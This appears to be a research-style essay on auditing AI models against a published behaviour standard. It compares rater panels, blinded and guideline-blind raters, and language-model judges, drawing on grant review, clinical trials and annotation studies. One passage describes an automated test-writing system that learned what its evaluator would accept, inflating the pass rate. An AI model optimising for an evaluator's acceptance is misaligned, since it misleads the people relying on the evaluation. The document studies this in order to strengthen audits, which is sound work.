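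A separate analysis compares the same panels and applications before and after discussion. Only 12 applications reached discussion in two or more panels. For these, the average gap between the most and least favourable panel grew from 0.71 points to 1.31 (p = 0.051). In the published scores, the gap widened for seven applications, narrowed for three and stayed the same for two. Three applications, including Molloy, account for most of the increase.

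Selection could also have produced some of this widening. A panel discussed an application only if its own reviewers had scored it well, so the panels that discussed the same application usually started with similar scores, which had more room to diverge than to converge. A third panel gave Molloy an average of 4.3 and never discussed it, so the comparison leaves out that panel's disagreement with the others.

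Pier and colleagues also found that panels moved further apart on applications where their own members had converged more (the two changes in range had a correlation of −0.606). They report a p-value of 0.005 for 20 data points from 10 applications, but the same correlation across ten independent pairs of values would give a p-value of about 0.06.

The within-panel figure of 0.665 includes members who had just heard the range and were expected to stay inside it, which would raise agreement even if the discussion had persuaded nobody. The 0.553 for the three reviewers is a better measure, although they announced their scores aloud and could copy each other.

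The study is therefore good evidence that discussion can greatly increase agreement within a group without improving agreement between groups, and weaker evidence that discussion drives groups apart.

### Other parallel committees

In an earlier experiment described by Pier and colleagues, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that judged the same 65 grant applications to the Academy of Finland. Discussion did not make the reviewers' evaluations more reliable. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports that the reliability between raters in that experiment was around 0.23.

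*Examining the value added by committee discussion in the review of applications* (Obrecht, Tibelius and D'Aloisio, 2007) studied applications for research fellowships. Two committee members scored each proposal against a detailed guide, then presented it to the full committee, whose members gave their own scores. Obrecht and colleagues concluded that the discussion made the process no fairer or more effective than the earlier scores alone. This finding is a reason to doubt the value of the meetings, but it doesn't show whether a second committee would have agreed with the first. Later papers sometimes cite the study as if it did. For example, *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists it among three experiments in which agreement across panels fell.

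Rastogi and colleagues also mention a similar study of hospital care. In it, 13 physicians reviewed the records of 95 patients with serious complications and judged how far medical care had caused the complications. They then discussed their differences in pairs and rated the records again. For the judgments of cause, reliability rose from 0.46 to 0.71 within pairs but only from 0.36 to 0.40 across pairs. For ratings of the overall quality of care, it rose from 0.35 to 0.58 within pairs and from 0.14 to 0.17 across pairs.

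Members of a pair also agreed better with each other than with outsiders before they had discussed a record, probably because they had learned each other's standards from discussing earlier ones. A rater's verdict is therefore fully independent only if the rater has not yet discussed any items.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest experiment, which took place at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. A random tenth of the 2021 submissions went to two committees that did not know about each other. For the 882 papers still under review when the first scores came out, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575. The correlation was 0.586 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had discussed the papers.

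The committees reached opposite decisions on 203 papers, or 23%, compared with about 35% if they had accepted papers at random. This corresponds to a kappa of about 0.35. But authors had withdrawn 118 of the papers after seeing the first reviews. *The Review Lottery* (2026) points out that these papers count in the total even though they could not produce a disagreement. Without them, the disagreement rate is 27% and kappa is 0.31.

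On 24 of the papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. An auditor with only one committee would have counted its decisions on these papers as some of the most reliable.

### When discussion changes little

Raters can also agree fairly well before they meet. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) analysed 24,897 applications for European Union research grants. Three raters scored each application remotely, then met to settle on a consensus score. Before the meeting, their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.67. Given how widely the scores varied, this figure is probably for the average of three raters, in which case the correlation for single raters was about 0.40. That is still much higher than the 0.090 among the NIH reviewers.

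The consensus scores correlated at 0.957 with the average of the earlier scores, and differed from it by ten or more points out of 100 in only 1.5% of cases. Discussion therefore can't explain most of the raters' agreement. The Marie Curie raters scored four or five separate criteria with fixed weights, which may have helped them agree, and their applications probably varied more in quality than Pier and colleagues' 25. But no application went to two separate groups, so the data can't show whether different raters would have reached the same consensus.

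Agreement within groups may also come from herding, in which people follow whoever speaks first. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, tested this at ICML 2020, another machine learning conference. For 1,544 borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed, they randomly chose whether to ask the most favourable or the least favourable reviewer to open the online discussion. The requests clearly affected who spoke first. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers who opened discussions had given an average score of 4.03 when the most favourable reviewer was asked and 2.76 when the least favourable was asked.

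The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104), and it was in the opposite direction from what herding would produce. Reviewers' scores converged to about the same extent in both groups, and the average score barely changed.

The trial makes it unlikely that the first speaker has a large influence, at least in written discussions where reviewers don't know each other's names. It did not test other kinds of influence, such as a chair questioning a score after everyone has spoken. Stelmakh and colleagues conclude that the cause of the spurious agreement in earlier studies is still unknown.

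These results suggest that discussion can produce agreement in two ways. Reviewers may settle near the average of their first opinions, as they mostly did at ICML and in the Marie Curie reviews. This hardly changes the group's verdict or its agreement with other groups, but the members' agreement makes the verdict look more certain than it is. Or the whole group may move to a new position, as the first Molloy panel did when it went from 3.0 to 5.0. Only a shift like this can create a convention that changes an audit's findings. An auditor can distinguish the two by comparing each group's final verdict with the majority vote of its members before discussion.

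Discussion may shift every group's ratings in the same direction. Rastogi and colleagues describe an experiment in which reviewers saw invented scores from fictitious colleagues and changed their own scores 47% of the time. Reviewers lowered initially high scores in 64% of cases but raised initially low ones in only 24%. If raters in an audit similarly accept an accusation of harshness more readily than a defence, every group's breach rate will rise, and the groups will still agree with each other. Comparing breach rates from before and after discussion would show the shift.

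### What discussion can legitimately add

Discussion is useful when someone has missed a fact. After NeurIPS 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues took papers on which two committees had disagreed and showed the chairs what the other committee had written. In 48% of the responses, the chairs called the paper borderline, and in 45% they stood by their own committee. But some disagreements arose because one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work.

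Groups miss many of the points that a parallel group raises. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used language models to divide the reviews of 298 of these papers into separate claims. The other committee made the same point for only 31% of concrete claims, which a reader can check against the paper (such as a missing comparison), and 40% of conceptual ones (such as a lack of originality).

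Reviewers were also often wrong about facts. A model checked their concrete claims about a subset of 101 papers and marked 18% as contradicted by the paper. The true error rate may be lower, because the model read the final versions, and authors may have added material after the review that reviewers had said was missing. Claims that both committees made were contradicted about as often as claims that only one made, so agreement between separate groups is no substitute for checking the facts.

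People may also agree more about facts than about judgments. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, had reviewers reassess the records of 50 patients who had died. Kappa between the first and second assessments was 0.64 for whether medical care had harmed the patient, but 0.32 for whether the harm was preventable. When the same reviewer did both assessments, kappa for preventability was 0.64. Individual reviewers seem to have judged preventability fairly consistently, but differently from their colleagues. Applying the word "needlessly" in the rule about harshness requires a similar judgment.

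*A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* reports simulations in which group adjudication improved a trial's ability to detect a treatment's effect when discussion reduced the number of wrong classifications. When discussion only made the assessors' classifications more alike, independent adjudication was better.

### Duplicate adjudication in an audit

An auditor can apply this evidence by giving the same disputed responses to two adjudication groups that never meet. Before either group discusses anything, every member records a verdict and a short reason for each response. The groups have the same training and written materials but different chairs, and each works through the responses in its own random order, since a ruling on an early case may shape later ones. If the auditor assigns raters to the groups at random, a difference between the groups that is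 larger than chance would explain must come from what happened in the discussions.

The groups should also judge some responses on which the original raters agreed, since a shared convention may be the only reason they agreed. *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)* describes how a second committee reviewed medical events from a clinical trial that a first committee had already classified. The second committee reviewed all the hospitalisations for heart failure, all the other major cardiovascular events that the first committee had rejected, and a random 10% of those it had confirmed. An auditor could similarly include every disputed response and a random tenth of the undisputed ones, then count each sampled undisputed response ten times when estimating agreement for the whole audit.

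The main result is the agreement between the groups' final verdicts. In this invented example, two groups of three judge 100 disputed responses, and a majority vote gives each group's verdict before discussion:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 is unanimous | 35 | 96 |
| Group 2 is unanimous | 38 | 94 |
| Both groups find a breach | 30 | 38 |
| Only Group 1 does | 20 | 30 |
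| Only Group 2 does | 18 | 8 |
| Neither does | 32 | 24 |
| Cohen's kappa between groups | 0.24 | 0.26 |

With only one group, the auditor could have reported that raters almost completely agreed after discussion. Comparing the two groups shows that discussion made the verdicts hardly any more reproducible. Group 1 raised its breach count from 50 to 68, while Group 2's fell from 48 to 46. The auditor should therefore look for a ruling that only Group 1 adopted.

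A confidence interval for kappa will usually be too narrow here, because one ruling can decide dozens of responses. Two groups also provide only one comparison, and one forceful chair could cause the difference between them. With twelve adjudicators, four groups of three would be more informative than two groups of six, because they allow six comparisons.

#### Logging the reasons for changes

To separate corrected facts from new conventions, someone outside the groups can record why each verdict changed:

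| Reason for the change | Example from the reply to the novelist |
|---|---|
| A fact about the response or conversation | The user had asked earlier for the bluntest possible assessment. |
| The wording of the published standard | The rule forbids only needless harshness, not all harshness. |
| A new reading or threshold | Any prediction of rejection counts as a breach. |
| No stated reason | A rater changes sides after the chair questions the verdict. |

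A factual entry should quote the passage it relies on. Liu and colleagues let their model mark a claim as contradicted only if it quoted such a passage, and they checked automatically that the quotation appeared in the paper. An entry about the standard should likewise cite the words it refers to, which makes it harder to present a new threshold as something the standard already says.

Once both groups have submitted their final verdicts, the auditor can also use the log to give each group the verified facts that the other found, without the other's verdicts or arguments, and ask its members to vote again separately. If this resolves a disagreement, the groups probably differed because one of them had missed something. Any remaining disagreement is more likely to be about how to read the standard. The auditor should keep the verdicts from all three stages.

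Groups of language models can use the same procedure, although their shared errors make it hard to form two independent groups. In *APRES* (2026), committees of models judged research papers more consistently than human committees did, and models from the same family agreed especially well. An auditor should therefore at least draw the two groups from different families.

Some ways of making groups more consistent would undermine the comparison. Pier and colleagues suggest moving reviewers between panels to spread scoring norms, or having every panel score a common set of standard applications. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, also propose teaching chairs about the local norms that panels develop, which is compatible with duplicate adjudication. Moving raters between groups would raise agreement even if it only spread one group's convention to the other, so an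 auditor should not move raters until both groups have given their final verdicts.

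## Raters who do not see the developer's guidelines

Two groups that never meet can still agree because both work from the same developer guidelines. An auditor can test for this with guideline-blind raters, who have not seen the guidelines. The auditor has to report whether these raters have read the published standard, because that determines how to interpret their verdicts.

### What an auditor can withhold

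The guidelines are only one of the things that can influence a rater:

| Withheld from raters | What this keeps out of their verdicts |
|---|---|
| Developer guidelines | Conventions that come from the developer's rulings and worked examples |
| Published standard | The standard's wording, so that verdicts reflect ordinary opinion of the response |
| Identity of the model and its developer | Loyalty, dislike and reputation |
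| The hypothesis, such as that a new model is less harsh | The tendency to see the expected result |
| Other raters' verdicts, including a grading model's | Copying and deference |

*Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* describes the Pygmalion effect, in which investigators who look for a particular response tend to see it in their results even when it is absent. An auditor who compares two versions of a model can easily hide the hypothesis from raters by mixing the responses in random order and describing the task without mentioning what the developer hopes to show.

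Users' opinions of a model may also depend on which model they think it is. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people complete three tasks with one of six GPT or Claude models. A web page either described the model accurately or presented it as a more capable or a less capable one. Before the tasks, people in the "more capable" group rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 in the "less capable" group. The gap narrowed with use but did not close, although the description had no significant effect on the quality of the work. Morabito and colleagues conclude that evaluations based on users' judgments should either hide the model's identity or measure users' expectations.

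The experiment measured general impressions, so it doesn't show that raters would misjudge individual responses. Also, according to the description of the procedure, participants answered the first questionnaire before they saw the web page. If that is accurate, the page cannot have caused the initial gap.

### Blinded assessors in clinical trials

Medicine has much better measurements of how such knowledge affects verdicts. In a clinical trial, outcome assessors judge how patients have fared, for example whether a wound has healed. Blinded assessors don't know which treatment each patient received. Blinding them is like hiding a model's identity from raters, so the results are weak evidence of how withholding guidelines affects verdicts.

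Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, analysed 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. For each trial, they calculated an odds ratio from each kind of assessor. This is the odds of failure with the new treatment divided by the odds in the comparison group, so a lower figure makes the treatment look better. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded verdicts gave an odds ratio of 0.50, unblinded ones would give about 0.32.

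The unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than their blinded colleagues in both groups, 35% fewer for the new treatment and 18% fewer for the comparison.

This bias occurred despite fairly high agreement. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. In the median trial, changing the verdicts on 3% of patients would have removed the difference in the estimated effect. An audit that compares two models can be just as sensitive to a few changed verdicts. Suppose blinded raters find 10 breaches in 100 responses from each model, and raters who know which model is the developer's overlook three of its breaches. The two sets of verdicts would agree on 197 of 200 responses, but the unblinded verdicts would make the developer's model look 30% less likely than the other model to break the rule.

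A later review of 24 trials with subjective rating scales, reported in Medical Xpress' *Clinical trials with nonblinded outcome assessors have high observer bias* (2013), also found significant bias in favour of the treatment. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* puts the exaggeration for subjective scales at 0.23 standard deviations. According to *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, reviews have found exaggerations of 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome.

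#### Studies that found no effect

Other large studies found no difference. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020) found no evidence that trials with blinded assessors gave different results, on average, from trials without them. It suggests that blinding may matter less than people often believe, or that the study's limitations may have hidden an effect. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found that the estimated harms were the same whether or not assessors were blinded (ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.94 to 1.07). The result for subjective outcomes was almost identical.

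These studies compared different trials, and trials that blind their assessors may differ from other trials in many ways. Hróbjartsson and colleagues instead compared two sets of verdicts within the same trial. *The impact of blinding on trial results* finds low-certainty evidence from comparisons between trials that unblinded assessors may exaggerate benefits, and moderate-certainty evidence from comparisons within trials that they probably do.

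An auditor would normally make a within-trial comparison, by giving the same responses to blinded and unblinded raters. But the average ratio of 0.64 doesn't predict the result of an audit, because the ratio in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using the average as a correction factor. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* adds that no method of analysis can reliably remove such a bias afterwards, so it is better to hide the model's identity from the start.

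#### Checking that raters are blind

Raters may recognise a model by its style or layout even when its name has been removed from the responses. To check for this, the auditor can ask them at the end of the project to guess which model wrote each response in a sample. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the audit should not describe them as blinded.

Auditors also need to explain how they kept raters blind to the developer's guidelines. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 trials, 18 of which relied on ratings by assessors or clinicians. All 18 reported blinding their assessors, but five did not state how they had maintained it.

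### Hate speech with and without guidelines

The clearest experiment on guidelines comes from Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly assigned 60 people in the UK to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The groups received different instructions:

| Group | Question | Further material | Raw agreement | Kappa |
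|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Guidelines | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The kappa is Fleiss' kappa, which works with more than two raters. Under the control group's definition, a post was hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group, or a person for belonging to one.

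The study needs a control group because the other two groups differ in several ways. People with guidelines had much more to read, and they were asked about criteria instead of their feelings. The control group was also asked about criteria but had only a brief definition, so its members would have agreed more if the question alone were enough to produce agreement. They agreed no more than people who gave their own views, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with only a brief definition tend to fall back on their own opinions.

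The group with guidelines differed from the control group in one other way, because its instructions also asked for "objective judgments" and told people to disregard their personal feelings. This wording could have raised agreement a little, but it is unlikely to explain a rise in kappa from 0.15 to 0.78.

The effect would probably be smaller on ordinary posts. Röttger and colleagues chose posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, and balanced each group of annotators between men and women to encourage disagreement. The responses in an audit would usually include more clear-cut cases, on which people agree without guidelines.

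#### Agreement without evidence of correctness

The experiment shows that guidelines can create agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreed verdicts are right, because it had no reference label independent of people's opinions. A manual with the opposite rulings on the disputed posts might have produced equally strong agreement on the opposite verdicts. Röttger and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They describe detailed guidelines as a way to make annotators apply one chosen belief, which is useful to a company enforcing its own content policy.

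The kappa of 0.78 could come from a clearer standard, a convention or both, and the paper reports agreement only within each group. An auditor would want to know how often the majority verdict of raters with guidelines matched that of the control group, and which rulings led to the differences.

The overall rate of hateful verdicts may be a poor guide to how far raters agree on which posts are hateful. If the percentages in the table are averages over pairs of raters, they imply that the rarer verdict made up about 17% of labels in the group with guidelines and 20% in each of the other two. If "hateful" was the rarer verdict in all three groups, the guidelines barely changed how many posts people flagged but greatly changed how far they agreed on which ones. Two pools of raters can therefore have matching breach rates even though they disagree about many individual responses.

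#### Examples that steer raters

Guidelines can also change verdicts without making raters more consistent. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) asked crowd workers to mark the important words in 100 film reviews under seven sets of instructions. Most left "important" vague. The most precise set defined a word as important if removing it would make the reader less confident about whether the review was positive.

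People with the same instructions agreed most when given the precise definition. Adding worked examples to a vague instruction did not increase agreement, but it affected what people marked. They marked 45% of the words on average when the examples highlighted whole phrases and 36% when the examples highlighted single words. Agreement between people with different instructions was mostly poor.

The choice of instructions also affected the results when Chiang and Lee used the marked words to score five methods for explaining a language model's decisions. Integrated Gradient scored highest under the precise definition but fell behind two other methods when the annotators had seen whole-phrase examples. Most of the findings about agreement did not hold for a second set of texts, short common-sense questions on which people agreed well anyway.

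An auditor who measured only how often raters in the same pool agreed could miss the effect of a rating manual's worked examples. If the examples of compliance were all blunt replies, raters might pass more blunt replies but still disagree with each other as often as before.

### Keeping the question the same

Comparing raters who see the guidelines with raters who don't is fair only if both groups answer the same kind of question. Guidelines often turn a broad rule into a checklist. Raters may have to record whether a reply predicted failure, insulted the user or left out advice, rather than decide whether it was needlessly harsh. The auditor then counts any "yes" as a breach.

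*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that asking people which features an item has, without showing them the rules, gives different results from asking whether the item breaks the rules. The researchers invented four sets of rules, covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in online forums. Each set prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal, and was applied to 2,000 images or short texts. One group of participants recorded whether each feature was present, without seeing the rules, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant reported at least one. Another group read the rules, said whether the item broke them, and chose the features that justified the verdict. Twenty people from each group judged each item.

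The checklist produced more verdicts of violation in all four settings. The difference was less than eight percentage points for clothing and comments, but 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. For meals, the two procedures gave significantly different verdicts on 37.8% of the items, and on 63.3% of those that people found contentious.

People who judged the rule directly reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often than the checklist group did. This suggests that the checklist produced more violations not only because one careless "yes" is enough to count as a violation. Telling the checklist group about the setting, such as whether clothes were for an office or a school, did not remove the difference. It also made no significant difference whether participants gave their verdict before or after considering the features, or whether the question was about "compliance" or "violation".

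Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when deciding whether someone has broken a rule. A mistaken finding of guilt could harm someone, whereas a mistake about a fact only misdescribes the world. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

If an audit's main pool fills in a checklist and its guideline-blind pool gives a direct verdict, the guideline-blind pool may find fewer breaches even if both pools understand the rule the same way. The auditor can ask both pools for a direct verdict first and collect checklist answers separately. The auditor can then see the effect of the guidelines by comparing the two pools' direct verdicts, and the effect of using a checklist by comparing the main pool's direct verdicts with its checklist answers.

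### Language models as raters

A developer's own language model may not be blind to the developer's guidelines even when its prompt contains only the published standard, because the developer may have trained it on the guidelines or on verdicts that followed them. Models from other companies are safer judges, though they may share errors for other reasons.

#### Judges without the original rubric

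Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, used judges of this kind to check an automated evaluator. They had built a system that uses language models to write English test questions for schools. A commercial evaluator, also based on a language model and using more than 100 criteria, passed 97.8% of the 9,074 questions in the final run.

The rate was high partly because the system had learned what this evaluator would accept. It had collected 44,844 corrections from the evaluator's earlier feedback and inserted relevant ones into its prompts. A model trained on its developer's guidelines has a similar advantage when the raters use the same guidelines.

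Chen and colleagues then gave 390 of the questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B. These judges did not know the evaluator's verdicts and used a short, separate rubric that limited rejections to serious defects, such as a wrong or incomplete answer key. Chen and colleagues withheld the evaluator's own rubric because supplying it "would manufacture agreement".

Each judge agreed with the evaluator on 77–79% of the questions, but the sample included extra questions that the evaluator had rejected. After adjusting for how rare rejections were in the full set, kappa was only about 0.13.

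The withheld rubric can't explain all of this disagreement. The three judges shared a rubric, yet they agreed with each other no better than with the evaluator. To isolate the effect of the evaluator's criteria, the same judges would have to assess the questions again with those criteria in their prompts.

Like the evaluator, the other judges accepted fewer fill-in-the-blank questions than multiple-choice ones, even with a different rubric. In a random sample of 100 questions of each type, the gap was 2 percentage points for the evaluator, 29 for Gemini, 10 for GPT-5.1 and 1 for Qwen. The gaps for the evaluator and Qwen were not statistically significant. The evidence for a difference between the formats is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 97.8% pass rate.

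#### Judges with a complete manual

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, took the opposite approach and gave models as much guidance as possible. At Cisco, they wrote a long document called a constitution for each category of harmful conversation. The one on harassment has more than 300 lines of definitions, decision rules and examples. These constitutions are developer guidelines in the sense used here.

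Three people and three models read the same documents and judged whether 392 conversations showed an intent to cause harm. The table gives the share of conversations on which each trio failed to reach a unanimous verdict:

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

Only the result for non-violent crime shows a large difference. The gaps in the other two categories amount to about two and four conversations.

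The comparison also favours the models, because Berlin and Swanda had used disagreements between models to improve the documents. Whenever models from different companies reached different verdicts, an AI tool traced the disagreement to a passage and proposed a revision, which a person reviewed. This process used other conversations, so the models had not seen the test cases. But it removed wording that models read differently, which is not necessarily the wording that confuses people. A manual revised in response to people's disagreements might have narrowed the gap.

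Some human annotators had also misunderstood the task. Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which the human majority and the model majority disagreed. They found that some annotators had chosen a single best category for a conversation instead of judging each category separately. Others had flagged alarming language without applying the decision rules. Better training might have reduced these errors.

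The models' agreement depended heavily on the full documents. In a separate set of real conversations, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations when they had only a short definition, and in 0.4 when they had the full document. Although Berlin and Swanda had based the short definitions on the full documents, the two often led to different verdicts on harassment and non-violent crime.

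As with the hate speech experiment, more detailed guidance produced more agreement but did not show that the verdicts were right. Readers also can't check the rulings, because Berlin and Swanda did not release the documents, which contain descriptions of harmful behaviour that people could misuse. An auditor using such a panel would also need to run the same models with only the published standard and report both sets of verdicts.

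### Compliance and approval

A developer may object that raters who have not read a standard can't judge whether a response complies with it, only whether the response seems good. Many people would like a reply that called a novelist's dull opening gripping, even though it would break a rule about honesty, and they might dislike a refusal that the standard requires. If these raters disagree with the main pool, the developer can reasonably say that they were answering a different question.

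This is a good reason not to use fully blind raters, who have seen neither the standard nor the guidelines, to measure compliance. It doesn't apply to guideline-blind raters who have read the published standard, because they lack only the developer's rulings on how to apply it. A developer that publishes a standard is telling users what to expect from its model, so a careful reader should be able to apply the text to ordinary cases.

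Fully blind raters are still useful as a separate pool, because they show how far the standard departs from ordinary judgment. With all three pools, an auditor can see whether the standard or the guidelines have more influence on the verdicts. In these two invented cases, each pool judges the same 100 responses and the table gives the number of breaches, or of unacceptable responses in the fully blind pool:

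| What the raters have read | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither text | 41 | 41 |
| The published standard | 38 | 26 |
| The published standard and the developer guidelines | 24 | 24 |

Raters in the main pool find 24 breaches in both cases. In Case A, reading the published standard hardly changes people's verdicts, and the guidelines account for most of the drop. People who read only the standard would find about 38 breaches, so the audit can report 24 only as the count under the developer's interpretation. In Case B, the standard accounts for most of the drop and the guidelines add little, so 24 is much closer to what people who read only the standard would find.

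The auditor also has to compare verdicts on individual responses, since differences in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals. For example, raters with the guidelines might pass 18 responses that the guideline-blind pool calls breaches, and call 4 responses breaches that the guideline-blind pool passes. The breach counts would differ by only 14, but the guidelines may have affected 22 verdicts. Some of these differences will be noise, so each pool needs several raters per response.

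The three groups in the hate speech experiment roughly match these pools. The control group behaved much like the group that gave its own views, so the result looks more like Case A. But a two-part definition is much shorter than most published standards, and a text with reasons and examples would probably guide readers better.

#### Asking fully blind raters

Fully blind raters need a question that doesn't contain the rule. "Was this an acceptable way to reply?" is suitable, but "Was this reply needlessly harsh?" gives away most of the standard. Because the wording of a question can change verdicts, the auditor should keep everything else the same, including the answer options and the information about the conversation.

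The other pools can also answer the question about acceptability, after they have judged compliance. If raters who have read the standard call a response compliant but unacceptable, they are probably applying the rule instead of their own preferences. If their two answers almost always match, they may be judging compliance by whether they approve of the response. They could also just agree with the standard, so the auditor should look at responses where the standard clearly requires something unpopular.

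#### Public opinion and the Model Spec

In its 2025 collective alignment study, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their views with its published standard, the Model Spec. Their views largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some parts of it in response to the differences.

Such a survey tests the Spec, not whether a model complies with it. If the public disagrees with the Spec, that may be a reason to revise it, but a model that follows the existing text is still compliant. Broad agreement with the Spec also does not show that people would apply it in the same way as trained raters. Almost everyone may agree that a model should be honest without needless harshness and still disagree about the reply to the novelist.

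### Showing raters the rulings afterwards

When the guideline-blind pool and the main pool disagree, the auditor can find out whether the published text supports the developer's ruling. After the guideline-blind raters have submitted their final verdicts, the auditor shows them the ruling behind each disputed response and asks how it relates to the standard:

| The raters' answer | How the audit should treat the main pool's verdict |
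|---|---|
| The text requires the ruling. | As a finding about the published standard, which the guideline-blind raters had misread |
| The text allows the ruling, but also allows others. | As a finding about the developer's interpretation, with the guideline-blind result beside it |
| The text conflicts with the ruling. | As a finding about the guidelines only |

Raters may accept a ruling because it looks official. To test for this, the auditor can show half of them the developer's ruling and the other half an opposite ruling, without saying who wrote either. For the reply to the novelist, one half would read that predicting rejection is acceptable when the user is about to submit the work, and the other half would read that it is always needless. If most raters in both halves say that the published standard requires the ruling they saw, they are deferring to whatever they read. If most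 accept the developer's ruling and reject the opposite one, the developer has some evidence that its ruling follows from the standard.

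## Testing whether the conclusion survives a change of raters

People who act on an audit usually need only its conclusion, for example that a model breaks a rule in fewer than 5% of responses, or less often than its predecessor did. Pools of raters can disagree about many responses and still support the same conclusion, or agree about nearly all of them and support opposite ones. An auditor with verdicts from several pools should therefore recalculate the conclusion from each pool's verdicts, as well as measure how well the pools agree.

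### Three judges of OpenAI's Model Spec

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote prompts that forced models to choose between two values. They then asked Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with the company's Model Spec. Each judge had the spec's full text and could call a response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Claude called 48.1% of 5,000 responses non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 36.5% for Gemini and 35.5% for o3. Fleiss' kappa for the three judges was 0.42.

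These rates and the published agreement between each pair of judges are enough to work out who flagged what:

| Judges | Agreement | Flagged by only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and o3 | 67.5% | Claude 22.5%, o3 9.9% |
| Claude and Gemini | 72.4% | Claude 19.6%, Gemini 8.0% |
| Gemini and o3 | 76.8% | Gemini 12.1%, o3 11.1% |

Replacing o3 with Gemini would change the reported rate by only one percentage point. The two gave opposite verdicts on 23% of the responses, but their disagreements ran in both directions and almost cancelled out. Replacing o3 with Claude would raise the rate by nearly 13 points.

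o3 flagged hundreds of responses that Claude passed, so Claude was not simply the stricter judge. For example, when a model explained how banks assess loans, o3 objected to the lack of a disclaimer about financial advice and Claude did not. In another case, a parent asked for a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote it. Claude objected to the omissions, while o3 accepted the course because it contained no falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the judges was consistently strict or lenient, and that most disagreements came from different readings of the Model Spec.

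The rule for combining verdicts can matter even more than the choice of judge. Zhang and colleagues looked at the prompts on which the OpenAI models' responses differed most. All five responses were flagged on 9.7% of these prompts when a flag required a majority of the judges, and on 49.4% when one judge was enough. These prompts were unusually difficult, so judges would probably differ less on ordinary conversations.

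### Rankings of search engines

Researchers who compare search engines have for decades studied the effect of changing raters. They ask raters which documents are relevant to a topic, then score each engine on how highly it ranks those documents. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) tested whether the ranking of engines depends on the raters. The study used three independent sets of judgments for each of 48 topics, according to slides from NIST, the US standards agency that ran it. Voorhees ranked the engines using many combinations of these judgments.

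The assessors often disagreed. Their overlap, which equals 1 when they agree completely, was only around 0.4. But NIST reports that the rankings of systems were very similar, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.938. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so about 97% of pairs kept their order.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the experiment with 43 more recent queries and four grades of relevance. The new assessors were eight search researchers, two for each query. Overlap was 0.15, yet Kendall's tau was 0.88 to 0.90. The new assessors often gave lower grades than the original ones, and most systems' absolute scores fell. A claim that a system had reached a particular score would therefore have been less secure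 than a claim that it beat another system.

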